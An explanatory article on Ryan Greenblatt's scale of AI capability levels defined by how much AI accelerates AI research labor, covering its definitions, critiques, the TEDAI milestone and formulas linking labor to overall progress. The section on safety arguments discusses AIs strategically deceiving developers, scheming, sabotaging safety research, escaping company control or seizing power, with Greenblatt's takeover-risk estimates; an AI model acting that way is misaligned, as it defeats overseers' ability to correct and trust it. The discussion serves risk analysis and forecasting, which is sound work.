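# Ryan Greenblatt's AI capability levels defined by the acceleration of AI research labor

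## What the labor multiplier measures and why Greenblatt chose it

The labor multiplier measures an AI system's capability by how many times faster an AI company's staff would have to work without the AI to be as useful to the company as they are with it. An AI with a multiplier of 3 is called a "3x AI". Ryan Greenblatt, then a member of technical staff at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed the measure in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in late December 2024.

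Greenblatt wrote for people who argue about misalignment, the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of what they argue about depends on how capable the AI is. For instance, human review of an AI's code may be a good safeguard if the AI is on the level of a junior engineer but useless if it outclasses every expert. Two people who disagree about the safeguard may have different systems in mind. Greenblatt wanted a common way to name the system being discussed. His scale runs from 3x and 10x AIs to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all remote work, and on to AI well beyond that.

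Greenblatt chose AI research because he worries about AI that greatly speeds up all kinds of research and development, and faster AI research soon produces more capable AI, which speeds up AI research further. He expects his numbers to apply to other research that people do entirely in software, if its results are as easy to measure and developers have optimized their AIs for it as heavily.

### Labor and computing power

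An AI company uses three main inputs to make its systems more capable. The first is labor, the work of the people (and now also the AIs) who think up ideas, write code and interpret results. The second is computing power for experiments, which they use to test the ideas. The third is computing power for training, which goes into the large final runs that produce a new model. More training compute generally yields a better model even without new ideas.

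Labor and experiments together produce software progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better algorithms and methods. Karthik Tadepalli writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running on it.

Greenblatt's multiplier measures only labor. He warns that a 5x acceleration of labor does not necessarily make AI research five times faster, because experiments still have to run on the same chips.

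### The definition and its conditions

In Greenblatt's definition, an AI accelerates research labor Y times if it helps an AI company make more powerful AIs as much as having its employees run Y times faster would. He illustrated this in a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after the AI company Anthropic had reported a large productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview. If taken literally, a 4x gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or trade it for technical staff who could somehow do four hours of work in every hour, just as productively and without burning out.

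Several conditions pin the number down.

The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries. For example, a hypothetical company with ten researchers who each earn $300,000 could spend $3 million a year on running the AI. Some limit is necessary because many systems do better with more computation, and an AI that helps only at a very high cost is not very useful. Because the limit is tied to salaries, the multiplier depends a little on what researchers earn and what computation costs.

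The comparison is with staff who have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023. By then ChatGPT had been out for about two months. A fixed date keeps the scale from resetting with every new model. If each system had only its predecessor to beat, a long run of modest improvements would never add up to a 3x AI, however much faster the staff had become. (The 2026 version of the trade leaves the staff with no AI help at all, which is a slightly different baseline. Given how little the models of early 2023 could do for a researcher, the gap is probably small.)

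Staff also get a reasonable time to adopt the AI, for example six months, and they use it widely. They need this time to learn which tasks to give it and to reorganize their work around it. During those months, the company does no further fine-tuning (additional training for particular tasks) and makes no further advances in elicitation (getting a model's best performance through prompts and tools). Without that restriction, the multiplier would mix the ability of one model with half a year of improvements to it. The condition is sensible but hard to observe in practice, because companies often replace a model within six months, usually while staff are still adapting to it.

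Finally, Greenblatt leaves out hardware research, such as the design of better chips. He calls this a pragmatic simplification. Hardware gains take longer than software gains to reach the data center.

### Why faster staff are worth more than extra staff

"Employees run three times faster" is a stronger claim than "three times as many employees", as the example of the invented company shows.

Suppose a company has ten researchers, each pursuing one line of work in which every project builds on the result of the last. If a project takes six weeks of thinking and coding, then over a working year of 48 weeks each line gets eight projects deep, and the company finishes 80 projects in all. If the researchers work three times faster, a project takes two weeks, so the company finishes 240 projects and each line gets 24 projects deep. If the company instead hires twenty more equally good researchers,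 it also finishes 240 projects, but they are spread across thirty lines that are each only eight projects deep.

The two companies make equal progress on projects that are unrelated to each other, but the fast company gets ahead when the best ideas come from seeing how the last project turned out. The fast company can also work like the large one whenever that is useful, because each fast researcher can handle three projects in turn, while the large company can't work like the fast one. The large company also has to keep thirty people informed of each other's findings.

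An AI whose help amounts to twenty extra colleagues therefore has a labor multiplier of less than 3. How much less depends on how well research divides into parts that people can do in parallel. This matters for AI because a company can run many copies of a model at once, and running a thousand copies does not give a labor multiplier of 1,000.

The word "employees" can also mislead, because the imagined speed-up applies to the whole staff and every part of their jobs, while real AI help is uneven. If the ten researchers spend half their time writing code and an AI lets them do that half ten times faster, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8. Averaging the two speeds, ten and one, would wrongly give 5.5. The company could do somewhat better than 1.8 by shifting to projects that need a lot of code, but the work that the AI doesn't speed up would soon limit the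 gain.

In an exchange with Greenblatt about AI timelines, one critic modeled an AI company as a few senior researchers deciding which large experiments to run, with their judgment limiting how fast the company progresses. In this model, AI that speeds up only the engineering gets them results sooner without improving their judgment, so making engineers ten times more productive makes the company's labor far less than ten times more productive. This is a fair reason to expect low multipliers from AI that mainly writes code, but the measure is still sound because a low multiplier would be correct in that case.

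### Labor or overall progress

Greenblatt measures how much AI accelerates research labor, rather than how much faster AI itself improves, because the latter depends on facts unrelated to the AI, such as how much a shortage of computing power slows research and how much of AI progress comes from better algorithms rather than more hardware. People disagree about both, and they should not have to settle them just to discuss whether a safeguard would hold against a given system.

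If two companies used the same AI, but one had plenty of chips for experiments and the other had very few, overall progress would speed up a lot at the first and hardly at all at the second. A scale based on overall progress would therefore put the same system at two different levels. The labor multiplier would be roughly equal at both. The AI would help less at the second company, but so would employees who run three times faster, since they would also be waiting for chips, so the effect of the shortage largely cancels out. Greenblatt considered measuring the acceleration of software progress, which would exclude growth in training hardware, but rejected it because it would still depend on the supply of chips for experiments. He claims that measuring labor avoids many outside influences, though not all of them.

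Tom Davidson also finds this separation useful. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he breaks the feedback loop of AI improving AI into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Recent evidence persuaded him that the step from capability to labor is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the step from labor to total effort only a little, and he still finds it plausible that scarce computing power will slow progress later. A single figure for overall progress would not distinguish between these two updates.

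Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' abilities, uses overall progress instead. As Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs, so applying the threshold requires information about those inputs too. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI, given the company's larger stock of research chips.

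Still, a measure of overall progress has the advantage that people can observe progress directly. A labor multiplier of three refers to a hypothetical company whose staff work three times faster, which nobody can observe. Greenblatt claims only that one could measure the multiplier in principle, and in practice the companies hold most of the evidence. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

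A blunter complaint came up in January 2025, in an online discussion of how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) and similar terms, after a reader suggested adding Greenblatt's levels to an explainer. The explainer's writer liked his sketches of what each level might look like, but found the idea niche, disliked the name, and got stuck drafting a paragraph on it when it came to telling readers why they should care. The reader replied that the measure helps people think concretely about how AI might develop, because it follows one real causal link without too much detail, whereas "AI that speeds up AI development N times" combines many causes. That is a good answer for forecasters and people who design safeguards. The complaint has some force for general readers, because the pace of AI progress is what would affect their lives, and Greenblatt deliberately chose to measure the acceleration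 of research labor, which is one causal step earlier.

### Task length, safety levels and impressions

One of the existing ways to name a level of AI capability was t-AGI, which rates an AI by the length of task on which it can match human experts. A one-hour AGI, for example, can do what experts do in an hour. Greenblatt doubted that task length would be the variable that matters, and he did not want to use terms that assumed it was. He also had no clear sense of what the various t-AGI levels would feel like, which level AI had reached, or how to measure this even in principle.

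A commenter added that it is unclear whether an AI has succeeded at a long task if it needs an enormous amount of computation to finish it. The commenter thought any workable definition has to mention resources, as Greenblatt's does with its limit on spending. Another comment argued that this matters less because the gap between what a system can do at a reasonable cost and at an absurd one may stay small, and the next improvement usually makes the expensive abilities affordable.

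Greenblatt's objection about measurement soon weakened. In March 2025 METR published a way to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. By August Greenblatt was using it himself. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he noted that this length had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days over the longer run, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before by this metric. METR's figure comes from a particular set of tasks, so it falls short of the full t-AGI idea, but it gave people a specific number to debate, which the labor multiplier lacked. That advantage has since shrunk, because the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR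 update from November. Better measurement would not settle Greenblatt's other doubt, which is whether task length is the right variable at all.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels were another candidate. At the time, the company had defined them only up to the third. It planned to define the higher levels by the protections a model would require, which Greenblatt expected to be mostly about security. Such a scale is useful for deciding how to handle a model, but it works poorly as a way to name what the model can do. Greenblatt had also already seen conversations go wrong because people guessed differently at what the undefined levels would mean.

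Greenblatt freely uses plain descriptions, such as "about as smart as a junior engineer", to give a feel for his levels. He does not want to define the levels by them, because people disagree radically about how smart existing systems are and there is no obvious test to settle it.

### The problem of AI-made training data

A commenter raised the hardest case for the definition by asking about reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In training, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Companies use other AIs for much of this, both to generate data and to evaluate answers.

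The commenter then applied the definition as written to a company whose employees think twice as fast but are not allowed to use earlier AIs to produce data or grade answers. This company might not be able to build an equally capable reasoning model on the same budget. The training method might fail without AI help, and the alternative could be so much worse that the faster staff would not make up for it. In that case GPT-4.1, or whichever model helped to train the first reasoning models, was already more than a 2x AI. The commenter thought this clashed with the intuition behind the scale, and it does, because a 3x AI is supposed to be something like a capable colleague, yet an old model would get most of the way there by producing training material. The January 2023 baseline weakens the argument a little, because the faster staff could use the models of that time, but those would have been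 poor graders.

In reply, Greenblatt narrowed the definition to count AI only where it speeds up work that employees might or typically would do. Reinforcement learning consists of running an AI to produce data, so a definition that counted all AI-made data would count the training process as labor. The narrower definition excludes an AI that writes out millions of attempts at mathematics problems, because no company would pay people to do that. It may well include an AI that designs the problems or writes the program that checks the answers, since employees do such things. Greenblatt admitted that the change made the definition less precise.

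How much less depends on whether anyone can specify what AI researchers typically do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has proposed a shared list of AI research tasks modeled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The list would include tasks such as writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next, and researchers could report how much AI helps with each. Epoch AI does not claim that the list would be enough to track progress toward automation, but it would at least let people check claims about what researchers typically do. The list would also need a date, because what employees typically do changes as AI takes over parts of the job.

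Greenblatt also offered a narrower alternative that covers only research engineering and measures how many times more productive AI makes research engineers. Researchers could test this with uplift trials, experiments that compare people working with and without AI. He thought this version was more straightforward in the short term but less meaningful later, presumably because engineering is a smaller part of what AI contributes once it can also do the rest of the research.

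The commenter accepted the narrower definition as reasonable for now, but pointed out that it could fail in the opposite direction. An AI might be mediocre at employees' usual work, and so speed them up less than twofold, yet be excellent at mass-producing training environments, the simulated tasks with automatic scoring on which reasoning models practice. If those environments were valuable enough, this AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, while still rating below 2x on the scale. The commenter did not think this was likely in the short term.

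The exchange also produced a compromise. An AI would reach the level if it doubled the speed of work that humans would otherwise do, or if overall AI progress ran more than 1.5 times faster, either because of AI or, on a looser reading, for any reason. The second condition would cover the mass producer of training environments, but it would also count everything that Greenblatt had chosen labor to exclude. On the looser reading, a company that bought chips fast enough would pass the test with an AI no more capable than before. The rule is therefore better suited to raising an alarm, where a false positive leads to some needless caution, than to measuring how capable a system is.

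## The levels, from 3x AI to AI beyond all human experts

The labor multiplier can take any value, but Greenblatt named only four levels of capability. He defined the lower two, 3x AI and 10x AI, by their multipliers, and the higher two, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI) and "very generally superhuman" AI, by comparing the AI directly with people.

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt also guessed what each level would feel like to work with, and where it would fall on the t-AGI scale of task length and among Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to the online explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an "expert" in t-AGI is anyone who can do the task, so a 4-hour AGI doesn't have to beat the best person in each field. Anthropic had not yet defined some of those safety levels, so Greenblatt had to guess their definitions too.

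| Level | What it would feel like | t-AGI | Anthropic's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | As smart as a weak junior engineer, but very fast and hugely knowledgeable | 4 hours | Late ASL-3 or early ASL-4 |
| 10x AI | As smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, with the same advantages | 2 days | Early ASL-5, perhaps late ASL-4 |
| TEDAI | As smart as a top human expert, and ahead of experts in virtually every field because of its other advantages | Over a year | ASL-5 or higher |
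| Very generally superhuman AI | No guess | No guess | No guess |

Greenblatt put three question marks after both "4 hours" and "2 days". In his descriptions, he assumes that companies will still build AI roughly as they did in 2024. He finds other cases much harder to say anything about and thinks they are probably further off.

Greenblatt expected 3x AI to arrive more than a year before very generally superhuman AI, but did not know how smoothly the multiplier would rise in between. Adoption may also lag, so that a company is still learning to use a 3x AI when a much stronger one arrives.

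### 3x AI and 10x AI

Greenblatt compared a 3x AI to the bottom quarter of Google's new junior engineers. A hire like that would not triple anyone's output, so most of the gain has to come from the AI's differences from the hire. He expected the AI to know an enormous amount, work very fast, keep going for a long time and be very good at a few seemingly random tasks. He also expected it to be better than the junior engineer at working independently and resolving software problems, but to look really dumb in certain ways and sometimes do very stupid things.

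Part of the speed-up from a 3x AI would come from staff working closely with it, as in the AI code editor Cursor, though the AI would be somewhat more independent. The rest would come from longer tasks that the AI does by itself, asking people for help when it needs to.

Greenblatt thought a 3x AI would probably not reach ASL-4 for its ability to do AI research, but might for its abilities in biology or cyberattacks. The multiplier doesn't measure those abilities, so two 3x AIs could need quite different precautions.

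A 10x AI would feel about as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would keep its advantages in knowledge, speed and independence, and some would grow. It would still be somewhat less reliable than a person in unfamiliar situations.

These impressions are the least precise part of the scale. A later commenter on the post predicted that a 3x AI would be smarter than Greenblatt had described, and suggested that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, already felt like a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. An AI can evidently seem as smart as a given engineer well before or after it reaches the matching multiplier.

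### Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI

Greenblatt wanted a name for the point at which human cognitive labor is obsolete. Some people call this AGI, but others use that term for less capable systems, so he coined TEDAI. An AI qualifies if it is strictly better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, finishes them at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much.

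The experts in this comparison, like the staff in the definition of the multiplier, can use only the AI of January 2023. Without that condition, the test could become circular. If a chemist in 2030 passed every question to an AI and handed in its answers, the AI couldn't beat the chemist, because it would be compared with itself. The condition also rules out comparisons with future experts whom AI has made far more capable than anyone today, which would make the threshold harder to think about.

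The cost condition originally required the AI to be two times cheaper than the expert. Greenblatt changed it when he realized that demand for the AI would eliminate the price difference. For example, if an expert charges $200 for an hour's work and an AI can do the same work with $80 of computing power, the AI passes. Employers then rush to replace experts with AI, which raises the price of computing power and lowers the expert's wage until both options cost about $120. The same AI now fails, only because demand for it changed the prices. Under the new condition, the AI may cost more than the expert, so converging prices do not disqualify it. Greenblatt also suggested keeping "2x cheaper" but calculating it with the wages and computing prices expected if AI were not automating any work.

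Greenblatt also stops using the labor multiplier to name levels at TEDAI. He guessed that a TEDAI might have a multiplier above 30, but called the figure very unclear because it depends on the AI's cost and speed and on how well research can be done in parallel. As long as people still do some of the work, a higher multiplier usually means that the AI can do more of what they do. Once they contribute nothing, one system may have twice the multiplier of another just because it is cheaper to run, so the multiplier is a poor guide to whether a safeguard would hold against it. Greenblatt adds that people understand even less about what AI will look like after this point, so a precise number would not help much.

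Greenblatt uses "very generally superhuman" to mean AI that is faster than people and far better in quality at virtually all cognitive tasks. He says this level is much less precise than the others. He calls predictions about TEDAI "merely very hard", and predictions about this level are harder still.

### Experience, cost and uneven abilities

A commenter objected to the definition of TEDAI because many jobs depend on experience that no AI will have by default. For instance, an engineer deep in the supply chain for AI chips may know one operation in great detail from years of running it. An AI might be able to take over the job after learning from the engineer for a month, but not on its first day. Under a literal reading of the definition, TEDAI has not arrived as long as many such jobs remain, even if AI already outclasses people at everything important. The commenter expected this to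 be true during a crucial part of the intelligence explosion, so the milestone could come much too late to be useful.

Greenblatt agreed that his definition left this open. He now uses the term for an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, putting aside narrow experience specific to the job. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model uses a similar idea, in which a task is "readily" automatable if organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could do so within a year. The commenter thought a year was too long because the milestones may be only months apart. Greenblatt's version sets no time limit, so people can still disagree about how much learning on the job counts as narrow experience.

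The commenter also pointed out, correctly, that human labor is not obsolete at a task that people do for a fifth of the price, so "totally obsolete" overstates what the definition requires. Greenblatt's alternative of "2x cheaper" at fixed prices has a similar weakness. Suppose the world pays people $20 for cognitive work for every $1 it spends on computing power. If AI turns each dollar of computing power into $2 of cognitive work, it does everything at half the price people charge, yet people still do ten times as much work as AI.

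In practice, no AI will be equally good at everything, which led the commenter to nearly the opposite complaint. A TEDAI has to meet the bar at virtually every task, including its worst ones. By the time an AI can do its worst task for only five times what an expert costs, it will probably be far better than experts at most others. The commenter therefore found it odd that Greenblatt described TEDAI as "roughly as smart as a top human expert". It would more likely seem much smarter than the experts in over half of all fields and have surprising weaknesses in a few. The commenter also suspected that AI would seem very smart before it did good work across many fields, because seeming smart is easier to train for.

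Setting job-specific experience aside partly answers this, since some of the tasks an AI does worst will depend on that experience. It doesn't address a general weakness, such as poor vision, that affects many jobs. If the commenter is right about how uneven AI will be, TEDAI would be considerably more powerful than an artificial top expert, and AI would probably transform many fields before TEDAI arrives.

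### The missing level

Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. He equated it with the "superhuman AI researcher" of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that can do the best human AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

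Full automation probably comes before TEDAI. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all remote work can also do AI research, so a TEDAI could automate the field if cost were no obstacle. But an AI could replace every AI researcher while still being worse than people at something the research doesn't need, such as vision, to use Greenblatt's example. It would have to make up for all such weaknesses to become a TEDAI.

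The gap between the two levels depends on how broad a range of skills AI research requires. In a debate about AI 2027, a skeptic argued that building better models takes a much broader range of skills than a typical machine learning PhD has, and asked whether an AI researcher would have to be a superhuman creative writer to improve its successors' creative writing. A defender of the scenario replied that human researchers improve models' writing without being great writers themselves. But the defender also expected any AI able to replace the best researchers to need to match people at most basic cognitive skills, including learning from little data, and so to be able to pick up other work quickly. On this view, nearly all work except vision and physical tasks would be fully automated at about the same time, and the gap before TEDAI would be short.

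In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt counts AI research as fully automated when firing all the humans who work on it would slow it by only about 5%. The definition allows for a small slowdown because people might always add a little. He distinguishes full automation from "parity", a term he takes from Ajeya Cotra. A company reaches parity when it would be better off firing those people than going back to the AI of 2020. At parity, people may still contribute a lot, as long as the AI contributes more. Greenblatt's median estimate of the time from parity in AI research to TEDAI is about 1.75 years, assuming parity comes before 2035. The time from full automation to TEDAI should be shorter, because full automation is harder to reach than parity.

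### TEDAI in later forecasts

The AI Futures Project adopted both milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of when AI will reach various abilities, puts the superhuman AI researcher before "TED-AI", defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To make this exact, the group imagines placing the AI in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, though not all of them, using half of the country's computing power for AI.

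This version avoids some of the problems with Greenblatt's. The three months give the AI time to gain job-specific experience. The limit on computing power serves as a cost condition without referring to prices, so changes in wages caused by automation don't affect the test. However, Greenblatt worries that the test is weaker than the group intended. Few remote workers are leading researchers, so an AI could automate 95% of the jobs and still be worse than the best people in some important science. He would also require that anyone hiring for remote work in any reasonably important area of research and development would certainly prefer the AI to the top human expert.

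The model also has a more exact counterpart to Greenblatt's highest level. In the model, an AI is a superintelligence when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. For a similar milestone that covers only AI research, the group measures these leads in standard deviations, a statistical measure of how much people's abilities vary. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, the AI has to be nine above that median. Forecasters can use this definition in calculations, but it is hardly easier to picture than Greenblatt's description, because nobody has met a researcher that far above the median.

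The project still uses both milestones, with somewhat different wording. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is closer to parity than to full automation, because people might still be able to add something to the AI's work. Anyone comparing forecasts of "automated AI research" has to check which version the forecaster meant.

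### The levels in safety arguments

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from April 2025, Greenblatt estimated the risk at three levels, assuming that the company makes no special effort against misalignment that is hard to notice. He put the risk from 3x AI at about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, meaning that he would be indifferent between the two. His figure was about 5% for 10x AI and 25% for AI just capable enough to fully automate AI research, a level he had originally left out.

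The estimate rises twentyfold from 3x to 10x AI for several reasons. More capable AIs do more of their reasoning in ways that people can't read, which makes it more likely that an AI will strategically deceive its developers without anyone noticing. Companies also use more capable AIs more widely and check their work less. And these AIs are more likely to succeed if they try to sabotage safety research, escape the company's control or take power.

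Greenblatt expects AIs to become capable enough that they might be scheming against their developers well before they pose most of the risk. A company that used a test for this level of capability to decide when to start worrying would therefore get its warning early. By the time the risk is large, he expects AI to be close to automating the work of research engineers, and such powerful AI should make it much easier to persuade people that misalignment is a danger. He thinks efforts to justify costly safety measures by demonstrating misalignment should focus on that later stage.

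Greenblatt calls the percentages very uncertain. They assume an AI with the properties he considers most likely, and he expects substantially lower risk if AIs keep reasoning in text that people can read. Two 10x AIs could differ in this respect, so judging the risk from an AI requires knowing how it reasons and what the company lets it do, as well as its level.

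## How faster labor turns into faster AI progress

A 3x AI speeds up AI progress by less than three times, because better algorithms supply only part of that progress and faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt accounts for both effects in a short calculation that converts a labor multiplier into an overall progress multiplier.

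### Greenblatt's conversion formula

Greenblatt assumes that software accounts for two fifths of AI progress and growth in computing power for the other three fifths. Of those three fifths, he roughly attributes two to companies spending more on training and one to better hardware. Faster research labor speeds up only the software part, while computing power keeps growing at its usual pace.

Let L be the labor multiplier and t the share of the gain that the company loses to the compute bottleneck. Then:

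overall progress multiplier = 0.4 × [1 + (L − 1)(1 − t)] + 0.6

The part in square brackets is the speed of software progress. A 3x AI raises labor speed from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Greenblatt guesses that the bottleneck removes about a quarter of this gain, leaving 1.5, so software progress runs 2.5 times as fast as normal. Overall progress then runs 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast, and a year's worth of progress takes seven and a half months.

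| Labor multiplier | No bottleneck | Greenblatt's guess | Half the gain lost | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 1.9x |

Greenblatt does not give a value of t for 10x AI, but his figure of 3.2x implies about 39%. He expects the share of the gain lost to the bottleneck to grow with the multiplier. He compares this to tax brackets, since a company keeps a larger share of the gain from the first doubling of labor than from the fourth. His figures imply a loss of 25% of the gain up to 3x and about 43% of the gain between 3x and 10x.

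The last column uses another rule that Greenblatt mentions in the same passage and also calls a reasonable starting guess. Under this rule, software progress speeds up by the square root of the labor multiplier, so 10x labor makes software progress about 3.2 times faster and overall progress 1.9 times faster.

Greenblatt's two rules give very different results. Under the square-root rule, a company would lose 63% of the gain from a 3x AI and 76% of the gain from a 10x AI, well above the 50% he used as his pessimistic case. The company would need 100x labor to get the 4.6x that 10x labor gives without a bottleneck.

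Greenblatt's later formula is close to the square-root rule. Thomas Kwa of METR reports it as research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 3x labor multiplies research speed by about 1.8, and 10x labor multiplies it by about 3.5. If software still supplies two fifths of progress, overall progress speeds up by about 1.3x and 2.0x, respectively.

### Slow corporations

One way to judge how much AI progress would gain from faster labor is to consider the effect of slowing labor down. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three hypothetical companies, with computing power measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

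| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies | World-class |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

All three companies in *Slow corporations* have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s running for a year, so they differ only in labor. AutomatedCorp represents a company that has fully automated AI research with 200,000 AIs. Each is as good as the best human researchers and works 50 times faster, so it does 50 years of work in a calendar year.

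Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to be at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little more, has to explain why extra labor stops helping at about the level today's companies happen to have.

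There are some possible explanations. Extra workers help less as a company grows, which is why the example cuts the staff only fivefold for the slower company but multiplies it by 50 for the faster one. A week is also an awkwardly short time for research, since people need much of it to get started. And a company may depend mostly on its few best researchers, whom SlowCorp lacks and NormalCorp already has.

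Another explanation, which Greenblatt doubts makes much difference in AI, is that companies already balance labor against computing power. Similarly, a farm would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. In AI research, though, the computing power used has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition model AlexNet of 2012, so there doesn't seem to be a narrow range in which both inputs are useful. Companies also didn't choose the current speed of their staff, because they can't pay for employees who think 50 times faster.

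A commenter pointed out that SlowCorp, with 625,000 H100s per researcher, would do badly partly because researchers developed today's methods for a very different ratio of chips to staff. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always worked under its constraints, but the commenter had no intuition about how well it would do. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that a limit just above today's pace would be a coincidence better than it supports a figure of 20x.

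### Senior judgment and Amdahl's law

The critic who modeled an AI company as a few senior researchers choosing large experiments expected AI to speed up research perhaps twofold, and certainly not tenfold. In this view, companies learn the most from full-scale experiments, because a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one. The chips are already busy around the clock, so faster engineers could not run ten times as many experiments, and AI engineers would need some of those chips to run. The critic also argued that if engineering time were the constraint, these rich companies would already have hired more engineers.

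Greenblatt replied that a shortage of chips would hold back progress but would not reduce the labor multiplier. The critic accepted this but still doubted that AI would make labor 10 times more productive.

Greenblatt thinks that engineering is most of the labor, and that people with relevant experience tend to rate fast execution at least as highly as good judgment. Engineers can also reduce the computing power each experiment uses, which eases the computing bottleneck. Hiring is a poor substitute for AI because no company can hire people who work ten times faster, day and night. The AIs wouldn't necessarily use many chips, either. Greenblatt estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, would cost about $400,000 a year if each ran a quarter of the time.

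It is still unclear how far small experiments can replace large ones. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, the main constraint on small experiments is the time it takes to code them, and AI could cut that time a lot. But some new algorithms work only at large scale, so a company that relied on small experiments would miss them.

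A different objection uses Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) applies it to the scenario's large multipliers: 5x for AI that codes better than the best engineers, 25x for the superhuman AI researcher, 250x for a "superintelligent" AI researcher and 2,000x for AI far better than people at everything. In the comments, the post's writer imagines AI research as 200 activities. If AI barely helps with ten that make up 1% of the work, research can speed up by at most 100x.

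AI 2027's multipliers measure how much faster algorithms improve, so they are not comparable to Greenblatt's labor multipliers. Under the square-root rule, AI 2027's 25x multiplier would require a labor multiplier of 625x.

Greenblatt answered the objection with an example from pure mathematics, which he assumes needs no computing power. If someone emulated the 1,000 best mathematicians, made a billion copies of each and ran them all 1,000 times faster, Greenblatt would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also consists of many different activities, but the copies could do all of them. In the same way, a superhuman AI researcher can by definition do the whole job, and it can be 30 times faster even where it is no better than a person.

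*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone, because the writer had thought the milestones covered a narrower set of skills than they do. The writer still found such large speed-ups hard to believe, partly because supplies of chips and human-made data would grow slowly. The broader definitions also suggested that the milestones might take longer to reach.

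Amdahl's law applies to a 3x or 10x AI, which still needs people for some of the work, but the labor multiplier already takes this into account. After full automation, the remaining question is how much more an AI could get out of the same chips. Greenblatt guesses that the best researcher at an AI company uses computing power about 10 times as effectively as the median one. On a simple extrapolation, an AI that was ahead of the best researcher by twice that gap would use it 100 times as effectively as the best researcher. Nobody knows whether the trend continues that far beyond human ability, and Greenblatt thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high.

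### Can labor replace computing power?

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. If labor L and computing power K both start at 1 and matter equally, the speed of software progress is:

speed = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily the inputs replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the square-root rule, and more labor always helps. If ρ is negative, progress has a speed limit that more labor cannot overcome without more chips. Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that this value puts the limit at about six times today's speed.

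For a 3x AI, the choice of ρ makes little difference. Software progress would be about 1.6 times faster with a ρ of −0.4, versus 1.7 times under the square-root rule. The difference becomes large only when AI supplies far more labor than people do now.

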